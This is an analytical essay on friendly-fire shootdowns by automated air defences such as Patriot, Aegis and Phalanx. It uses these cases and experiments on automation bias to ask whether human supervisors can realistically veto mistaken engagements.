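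The battery could send Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they may have made no difference that night, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

Also, the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

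The Ministry of Defence calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, whether or not a computer fires by itself. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army urged commanders to make every effort "to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive read this as advice against automatic firing, but the Army may have meant batteries without links to headquarters.

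A minute is much longer than a ship's crew gets against a fast sea-skimming missile. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the original classification was right, because the battery itself appeared to be the target. The Army had also trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

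US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Command officials said a failure in the Tornado's transponder led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that the crew followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes. Of its eight contributory factors, five concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures, and only one the Tornado's own equipment. Britain had an interest in spreading the blame, but its findings are specific, and the Defense Science Board later identified several of the same weaknesses.

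The board also found that the Tornado crew followed the published speed and height procedures, but the people who wrote them had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. This corrected an early rumour, repeated by Government Executive, that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait.

### The F-16 that fired back

A day later, an American F-16 pilot hit a Patriot radar with an anti-radiation missile. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports Central Command's first account that the pilot fired after the battery's radar locked on to the jet about 30 miles south of Najaf, and that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

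The pilot was right that a radar was tracking the aircraft but wrong about who owned it. The Defense Science Board says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes an F-16 pilot as saying, "Those guys were locking us up on a regular basis". He was glad that no one was hurt, but also that the Army had one fewer radar to target him with. The Air Force maintained that the pilot who fired had not known the radar was American.

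According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If that is right, no human was supervising the battery when it picked out the jet. The account may be unreliable, because Government Executive published it four months later, before any inquiry had reported, and the same article gives the wrong date for the Tornado incident. The article also doesn't explain why a system in automatic mode tracked the F-16 without launching at it. The pilot may have fired first, or the battery may have been in a mode that launched only at ballistic missiles.

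The battery wrongly tracked a friendly jet, and the pilot wrongly took the tracking as a sign of hostility. This resembled the imagined exchange between two automated forces, except that one side was a person and the exchange ended after one shot. The Tornado's loss had probably made such an exchange more likely. Lambeth records that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi missile system, and that several had released chaff, manoeuvred hard and called for help when a Patriot radar locked on to them.

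### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The two accounts of the shot differ over whether anybody meant to fire.

The official account is a summary that Central Command released 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the missile's target. As the reports reinforced one another, operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary does not explain how the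 jet was mistaken for a much faster missile.

Hawley gives a different account, in which the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Patriot interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker detected no missile and locked on to White's jet, which was nearby. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

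By his account, commanders wanted a second look before each shot after the loss of the Tornado, so they kept their launchers on standby. The computer could still select targets in automatic mode, but it had no launcher ready to fire at them. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The tactical director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

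Before the Tornado incident, an operator had to intervene to prevent a shot in automatic mode. Putting the launchers on standby was a safeguard, but it meant that an operator caused a shot by making them ready, following an order that did not sound like permission to fire.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile on the order than on the track. Hawley says the tactical director's words were "tantamount to an order to engage", so Central Command may have described the same instruction by its effect. On the track, one account says two batteries mistook the jet for a missile, while the other says the missile was a phantom that had nothing to do with the jet. Perhaps the same interference reached both batteries, in which case their agreement was very weak evidence of a real missile.

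Hawley led the Army's later study of human performance in the shootdowns, so he knew more than most outsiders, and his account explains what the official summary leaves out. But he wrote it nearly 14 years after the event, and he had a reason to want to be proved right, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. Neither account is conclusive while the full investigation remains secret.

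Aborting the missile after launch could still have saved White. An Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence by then to abort it, and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That might have been disastrous in a heavy attack, because crews often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, but Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire. The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It keeps the launchers ready but stops the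 system from launching until an operator explicitly consents to the engagement.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board's task force judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The task force also had to explain why Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft.

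Part of its explanation is the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which the nine enemy missiles arrived, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. With 60 batteries in the field, there could have been up to 2.5 million encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. The true number was lower because most aircraft never came near most of the batteries, but at that upper limit, a mistake that happened once in a million encounters would have happened two or three times.

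Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft, but it shot down only one in about 20,000 friendly sorties. The first figure matters more to a commander judging whether a launch is justified, because it compares mistakes with real attacks. The two figures differ so much because only a small share of tracks were hostile.

One of the three shortfalls the task force identified was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that tests since the early 1990s had exposed communications problems when air defences tried to tell friend from foe. The Army's briefing described how IFF could fail without any enemy involvement. During tests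 and exercises, so many friendly systems queried the same aircraft that they overloaded its transponder, which had an effect similar to jamming.

The second shortfall was the lack of a shared picture of what was in the air. The task force found that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft were not linked well enough to share their tracks, and could not match tracks well enough to agree on which ones referred to the same object, although people tend to assume that they do both. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

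The third concerned the operating protocol, which was largely automatic, and the Army had taught operators to trust the software. The task force accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq fired a missile at a defended area only about once every three days. Commanders were using settings meant for a saturation attack while the skies were full of their own aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control and friendly aircraft to have safe return corridors.

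These findings support a narrower criticism than blaming the machine for shooting down the jets. Better IFF could have saved the Tornado, even with loose criteria and a trusting crew. It might not have helped White if the computer was aiming at a false target, because a false target has no transponder and the F/A-18's reply would have belonged to a different track. The task force cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

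### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the launch of two missiles; the ship's Aegis combat system did not fire them by itself.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with what Aegis had recorded. Crew members reported a fighter that was descending and picking up speed, but the recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code.

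In one error, an operator reported a military IFF (identification friend or foe) code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought the code had probably come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas rather than the airliner, because the operator had left his IFF query aimed at the airport instead of moving it with the airliner's track. The airliner also did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which were on a military frequency that it could not receive.

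The report that the aircraft was diving is harder to explain, because the correct altitude was available on the ship's displays. The inquiry suggested that stress and an expectation of attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, each new reading seemed to fit that identification. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and had judged that it was not a threat.

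Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. That was several times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had, although the ship's captain was also directing a gun battle and learned of the aircraft only partway through those seven minutes. The crew in the Gulf misread accurate measurements from the ship's computer, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a false label from theirs.

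Aegis might still have fired on the airliner in automatic mode, even with every measurement correct, if the crew had set a rule that covered the heights and speeds of attacking fighters and treated the lack of a military IFF reply as hostile.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) treat Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns as examples of one problem, along with the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International 752 over Iran in 2020. They argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". This description fits the Patriot cases better than that of the cruiser Vincennes, whose captain played a large role, acting on what his crew told him. Bode and Watts support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and because they chose four failures, their cases cannot show how often supervision succeeds.

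### Chaff and machine-gun fire

The clearest public example of a gun firing at the wrong target without human approval came in February 1991, when Iraq launched anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri released chaff to draw them away. The frigate USS Jarrett was a few kilometres off with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fired on the chaff, and several rounds hit Missouri but caused little damage.

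The decoy cloud fooled a Phalanx gun on its own side. A drifting cloud should fail Phalanx's speed test, and the usual brief accounts do not explain how this one passed. They do show that checking only whether to shoot at an object is not enough. The burst hit the battleship beyond the cloud, and Phalanx had no rule to keep its fire away from that ship.

In a different kind of error, Israeli Iron Dome batteries near Gaza reportedly launched about ten interceptors in March 2018 when no rockets were on the way. The Israeli military blamed machine-gun fire from the territory. Iron Dome predicts where an incoming object will land and fires if that spot needs protection. A burst of bullets on a high, curving path may have resembled a salvo of rockets closely enough to trigger a response. Public accounts do not make clear whether an operator approved the launches.

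Nobody seems to have fired the bullets to fool the radar. But once the press published the explanation, anyone with a machine gun near the border had a possible way to make Israel waste expensive interceptors. Militaries therefore have a good reason to correct such faults quietly.

### USS Gettysburg

More than 36 years after Vincennes, another American cruiser with Aegis shot down an aircraft it should have recognised. Early on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, but its crew survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the second deactivated before impact. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it passed close enough to shake the other aircraft, whose crew watched the missile fall into the water.

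The Navy published its investigations a year later. The jets appeared as "unknown" contacts on Gettysburg's screens, and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). They had reason to fear an attack because the carrier group had struck Houthi targets in Yemen hours before, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

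Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. At 11:25 the carrier group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by then it was too late for it to prevent the loss. Word of the mistake spread through the group over the next few minutes without anybody giving an order. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

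The failures again involved IFF and the links between units. Air Force Times lists problems with Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their tracks, as well as unaddressed IFF faults and rushed training. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF displays could show stale information, that replies in the newer encrypted Mode 5 were missing, and that the system sometimes failed to match reports with the right tracks. The sailors on watch did not know which of their identification functions were working.

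That last detail may matter most, because how strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy depends on how reliable the equipment is. Suppose an enemy never sends a valid reply and the ship's display shows 99 of every 100 friendly replies. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 100. If faults hide half of the friendly replies, it only doubles those odds. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat a missing reply as much stronger evidence than it is.

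Investigators nevertheless put much of the blame on the captain. According to Task & Purpose, they found that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The Washington Times reports that other evidence available at the time should have shown that the jets were friendly. The lawyer's observation shows that somebody in the group could see the correct identity, but the information did not reach the captain in time. Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier group only three days earlier, which probably made matters worse.

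The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. The Aviationist puts the Navy's spending on corrections to Aegis at $55 million, which suggests that the Navy didn't regard the shootdown as only one officer's mistake. On Gettysburg, as on Vincennes, a person decided to fire, not an autonomous weapon. But a rule in automatic mode would have had to work with tracks that the ship had failed to identify and an IFF display that could leave out friendly replies.

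### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The largest recent loss, of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, has the least public explanation. It happened during the American war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

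The "air defences" that shot down the three US F-15Es may have been fighter aircraft rather than a missile battery on the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Central Command would not comment during the investigation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that in September the Congressional Research Service's figures still listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, which confirms the type of loss but not the weapon.

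If a pilot in a crewed fighter shot down the three F-15Es, the incident was a case of human misidentification and provides no evidence about automatic defences. If a ground battery did, its operating mode would matter a great deal. Until an inquiry establishes which it was, the incident should not be counted as evidence for either side of the argument about autonomy.

### Did an enemy trick cause any of these shots?

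No published inquiry into these incidents attributes a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft to deliberate enemy spoofing. The Tornado did not answer IFF queries because of a fault, and friendly queries overloaded IFF transponders in exercises. Hawley attributes the false track before White's death to interference and does not mention an enemy. Missouri's chaff was a deliberate deception, but it came from the American side.

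Enemies have deceived air defences in other ways, as Russia has with its decoy drones over Ukraine. Shooting down a decoy wastes an interceptor, which is a less serious error than killing a friendly pilot.

There is some reason to take the lack of cases seriously. An armed force that had shot down an ally would probably find it less embarrassing to blame a clever enemy than its own equipment, training and commanders, yet these inquiries blamed their own side. The British board had the Tornado's recorder and wreckage, and considered and rejected several other explanations. Ordinary faults were enough to explain what happened in 2003 and 2024, too.

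The public record is nevertheless a poor guide to how often enemies have tried such tricks or succeeded. The Defense Science Board published only a few pages of summary and kept its full report classified. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) found that secrecy still surrounded both Patriot investigations ten months after White's death. Central Command released its account of the F/A-18 another ten months later, but did not explain why the operators had seen a missile. The Navy redacted parts of its Gettysburg report. Some suspected cases are known only through unconfirmed reports, such as those Trench Art mentions of a Ukrainian Patriot shooting down the first F-16 that Ukraine lost, in August 2024.

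Both sides would have a further reason to keep successful spoofing secret. The defender would not want to reveal a weakness that other enemies could use, and the attacker would want to use the same method again. Interference can also be hard to trace afterwards, particularly if nobody recorded the raw signals.

The incidents that reach the public are also a biased sample. A dead pilot or a missing airliner leads to an inquiry, but an interceptor fired at a false radar track will most likely hit nothing and leave no wreckage for outsiders to find. If Hawley is right, the shot that killed White was fired at a false track, and it became public because the interceptor's seeker found a real aircraft nearby.

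## Can a human supervisor stop a mistaken engagement?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the authority to hold fire, and still launched. Time alone does not make a veto work. Four conditions have to hold at once:

- The supervisor notices that the weapon has chosen a target.
- The supervisor has evidence that the machine lacks.
- There is time to judge that evidence before a stop order comes too late.
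- The supervisor has the authority to stop the engagement and a working link to the weapon.

A supervisor's veto can succeed no more often than its least reliable condition holds. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of the four conditions holds in 90 percent of mistaken engagements, independently of the others. The supervisor can then stop about 66 percent of them. If the second condition holds in only 10 percent, the supervisor can stop about 7 percent, and perfect attention, unlimited time and an unbreakable link would raise that only to 10 percent.

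### When the supervisor sees only the machine's display

Spoofing undermines the second condition. An operator's screen mostly shows the computer's output: a symbol, a label, a speed and a heading. If a false signal causes the software to identify a threat wrongly, the screen shows an ordinary hostile track, and a supervisor who reads it carefully will reach the same wrong conclusion. More time does not help if the supervisor spends it studying the same display.

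Suppose a weapon chooses 1,000 targets and is wrong about 10 of them. One supervisor has a separate source of evidence and stops 8 of the 10 mistakes, but also stops 5 percent of the justified shots. A second supervisor has only the display, on which the mistakes look exactly like real attacks, and stops 5 percent of mistaken and justified shots alike.

| Supervisor (illustrative) | Mistaken shots stopped, out of 10 | Justified shots stopped, out of 990 | Justified shots lost per mistake prevented |
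|---|---|---|---|
| Has separate evidence | 8 | about 50 | about 6 |
| Sees only the display | 0.5 on average | about 50 | 99 |

The second supervisor does no better than a random device that cancels one shot in twenty. A more cautious supervisor would stop more mistaken shots, but would still cancel 99 valid shots for each mistaken one, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them.

To recognize a mistaken engagement, a supervisor needs evidence from a source the false signal did not affect, such as a camera image, a flight schedule, a radio call from a pilot or a report from another ship. The evidence also has to arrive in time, which the lawyer's observation on the night of the USS Gettysburg shootdown did not. An attacker can deliberately cause the same delay by jamming the radio while spoofing the radar.

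### Hawley's case against monitoring

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make air defence crews vigilant at the right moment. Vane commanded Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defence school, and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, the psychologist who led the resulting study, concluded that people are bad at this kind of vigilance.

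He first argues that watching for a rare event is mentally tiring, and that people cannot keep it up through long uneventful periods. When a system works well for months, its crew also comes to believe that checking is unnecessary. Operators have more to watch even though they have less to do, because automated systems have more components whose status can change.

When something goes wrong, operators have to work out what is happening before they can decide whether to intervene. Someone who has been directing each engagement already knows which aircraft are nearby and which tracks look odd, but someone who has only been monitoring has to work this out from the beginning. Hawley thinks this is what Vane meant by "one minute of panic". People who rarely control a system by hand also lose the skill to do so.

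Hawley therefore argues that automation does not reduce the need for training. To know when to overrule the computer, operators must understand how it classifies tracks and where its rules are likely to fail, which is harder than learning to follow a procedure. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the Army gave its Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley wants trainees to practise on difficult cases, though he concedes that it is hard to prepare operators in simulators for the extreme situations in which they are most needed.

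American policy required "positive human control" over automated weapons. According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement. He regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

After the 2003 losses, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to the firing decision and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that soldiers still left the job before they were good at it, and that similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. This matters for deception because a competent enemy will try to show the crew something it has not practised.

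His evidence is limited because it comes from decades of close observation and other people's research, mostly on one weapon, and includes no figure for how often a supervisor misses a mistake. He thinks a crew facing a large ballistic missile attack needs automation, and warns that supervisors who distrust the system can interfere too much.

Hawley also names organisations that do stay alert, including air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the deck crews of aircraft carriers. He says Patriot units did not meet that standard. The comparison slightly overstates how well a missile crew could supervise, since controllers and deck crews handle traffic throughout their shifts, while a missile crew may wait weeks for a target. Still, it suggests that an armed force could get better supervision than Patriot had if it committed the resources.

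### Experiments with false advice

A supervisor may approve a wrongful shot because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. They may also veto a necessary one because of *algorithm aversion*, the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times without time pressure, and then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from what the survey called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and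 could keep or change their first answer.

Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident.

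Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, though, because some of the advice was correct. The respondents were also poor at telling the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given 50. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often a competent operator would accept a false label.

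A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to that question. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had some university education. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

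| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed false AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was false | 8.3% (95% interval: 4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |

The third row is the relevant one for supervision. The first two figures in the second row look smaller because about half the rounds they include had correct advice, which could not mislead anyone.

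The cadets did much better, and the gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The two groups took the test about three years apart, and the cadets had chosen a military career, so training is only one of several differences between them.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing, whereas the comparison group barely reacted to the description. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is normally sensible, but it could hurt cadets in a deception, because an enemy may have found a signal that fools even a well-tested weapon. Kahn and colleagues also cite a research review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate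 than when its accuracy varied. So although a more reliable weapon makes fewer mistakes, its supervisor may miss a larger share of them.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of rounds and the public in 45 percent. These figures probably overstate how often people reject good advice, because the totals behind them seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. Those totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

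Even 8.3 percent may be too optimistic for a real supervisor. The cadets judged a picture for themselves before learning the machine's answer, so they had separate evidence by design. An air-defence operator often sees the machine's label first and may have no picture. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, far too short to test Hawley's claims about boredom. It also did not test whether people notice a problem when no machine alerts them.

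### An experiment with a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a task much closer to vetoing an autonomous weapon. Twelve people, including students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, with three people assigned to each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action, using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand.

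During the mission, headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message. The computer's plan did not account for these cancellations, so the operators had information that the computer lacked. They also had the authority to stop the shot and, at the highest level, up to half a minute to do it.

Each person completed an easier session with 7 unexpected events and a harder one with 13. Across all four levels, the operators let weapons hit 7 wrong targets in the harder session and 1 in the easier session. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the harder session and two in the easier one, so the operators failed roughly 7 times in 36 and once in 24.

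Workload had a statistically significant effect, but the level of automation did not. People with the veto box hit more wrong targets than those at the two middle levels, although they scored best on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. But people at all three lower levels fired the weapons by hand, and those groups differed only in how much the computer helped them plan. The group with the least help, a table of text instead of a graphical timeline, also hit more wrong targets than the middle groups, which automation bias is unlikely to explain. With three people per group, the experiment is too small to distinguish the effect of a bad default from that of a few tired or distracted operators. It does support the conclusion that busy people can miss a cancelled target even when they have the time and information to avoid hitting it.

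Some overloaded operators concentrated on two of their four drones at a time. They missed some targets but did better than those who tried to watch all four. An air defence supervisor might do the same, which would leave the other engagements on the screen unsupervised.

### Fire unless stopped, or hold unless approved

A designer or commander has to decide what the weapon does if the supervisor does nothing. It can fire unless the supervisor stops it, or hold fire unless the supervisor approves.

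| Situation | Fire unless stopped | Hold unless approved |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is overloaded | The weapon attacks targets that nobody has checked | Attackers that nobody has checked get through |
| Jamming cuts the operator's link | The weapon keeps attacking and nobody can stop it | The weapon does not fire |
| The operator is not paying attention | Mistaken shots go ahead | Real attacks succeed |
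| The operator believes a false label | The weapon attacks the wrong target | The weapon attacks the wrong target |

The defaults produce different results in the first three rows and the same result in the last. Where they differ, which is safer depends on whether a wrongful shot or a missed attack would do more harm. Requiring approval protects against inattention and a broken link, but not against a deception that fools both the person and the machine.

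If a weapon needs approval to fire, an enemy can keep it from firing by jamming its link to the supervisor. If it fires unless stopped, an enemy can cause a wrongful attack by creating a false target and then jamming the link so that nobody can call it off. A Phalanx gun is much less vulnerable to this than a distant drone, because its crew is on the same ship and can cut its power, while the drone's supervisor may depend on a single radio link.

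*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, opens with a fictional scene that illustrates the danger of waiting for approval. An American destroyer sails past a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission because the country is at peace. Missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound. When the alarm sounds, the crew has less than five seconds, and the ship's own missiles launch too late.

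Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement have assumed there will be time for it. That assumption was wrong for the frigate Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby when two missiles hit the ship. But letting the weapon fire unless a supervisor vetoes the launch would not provide real supervision either. A supervisor could hardly veto a mistaken launch in five seconds, so the realistic alternative is a weapon that nobody controls during that attack.

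If the missiles in the story were false tracks, an Aegis ship in automatic mode would launch real missiles at nothing near a Chinese base. Montgomery acknowledges that an accidental launch there could look like an American attack and raise the risk of conflict. The case for automatic fire is much stronger once a war has begun, because real incoming missiles are more common and a mistaken launch is less likely to start a conflict.

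Experiments give little support for a general preference between requiring a human's consent and giving the human a veto. Cowen and Williams favour requiring consent because it keeps people engaged. Cummings and Mitchell report that one earlier study of drone operators found advantages for consent over manual control, while results for the veto varied between studies. In their own experiment, the group whose computer made recommendations performed worst under heavy workload. But those recommendations were about scheduling, and the operators' problems came from requesting too many delays, so the experiment was not a direct test of approving shots.

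Approval can become a formality if an overloaded operator keeps up by accepting every target label. The records would then show that the operator approved each engagement, even though they contributed nothing to the decision.

### Stopping the system instead of the shot

A supervisor can prevent many more mistaken attacks over an hour than over a few seconds. Suppose a fault makes a weapon attack a harmless object every 30 seconds, and its supervisor needs two minutes to understand the problem and switch the weapon off. The supervisor is too late to stop the first four attacks but prevents the other 116 in that hour.

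A supervisor can also notice a repeated error more easily than judge a single track, because repetition provides evidence that did not exist when the weapon chose its first target. One interceptor that hits nothing could have missed a real target. If five in a row hit nothing, and each was fired at a track from the same direction, the crew has good reason to suspect the radar.

A supervisor can also act before any mistake. An officer who knows that friendly jets will return in ten minutes can take the weapon out of automatic mode until they land, without having to recognise any of them on a screen. In 1991, USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff and hit the battleship beyond it. Although nobody could have been expected to stop the burst, someone could have noticed beforehand that a friendly ship was a few kilometres away and that an automatic gun might fire towards it.

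This kind of supervision meets the four conditions far more easily because the supervisor has minutes or hours, can use information from outside the weapon, and can arrange a second way to switch it off. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of a gun even when it fires too fast for anyone to veto an engagement.

An off switch prevents nothing if a fault causes one wrongful shot and then does not recur for months. It can also fail when people do not understand what it does, as Hawley's account of the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 suggests.

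Switching off the weapon also removes its protection. After the second Patriot loss, the Air Force banned Patriot from firing without its permission, which Hawley says in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". An enemy could try to provoke such a ban by sending enough convincing decoys to make the defenders lose confidence in a weapon that works.

### Does the supervisor mainly absorb blame?

Critics object that human oversight can give an organisation someone to punish who had no real control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which lends the objection some support.

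*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) draws on philosophical accounts in which a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. Both conditions bear on whether a supervisor can fairly be blamed for failing to veto an engagement. A supervisor who sees only a forged track does not understand the situation, and one who has two seconds to react cannot affect the outcome.

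The team also tested how responsible people feel. 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies and had up to seven seconds to choose a response to each. A simulated AI let some participants choose from all six possible actions and restricted others to four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and the participants then rated their own responsibility.

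People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The group with one action also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI had removed all the wrong actions.

Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not resolve the emergency. An operator who must either approve a shot or let a missile hit the ship may be in a similar position.

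The experiment used volunteers and a delivery drone, and it measured how responsible the volunteers felt, not whether a court or a commander would blame them. It supports the claim that supervisors can lose their sense of responsibility when they have no real choice, but it does not show that armed forces appoint supervisors in order to blame them.

There is also evidence against that stronger charge. Central Command announced in December 2004 that the F/A-18 shootdown warranted no disciplinary action, and the British inquiry into the Tornado mostly criticised criteria, procedures and training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. Kahn and colleagues add that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with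 the senior officers who wrote them.

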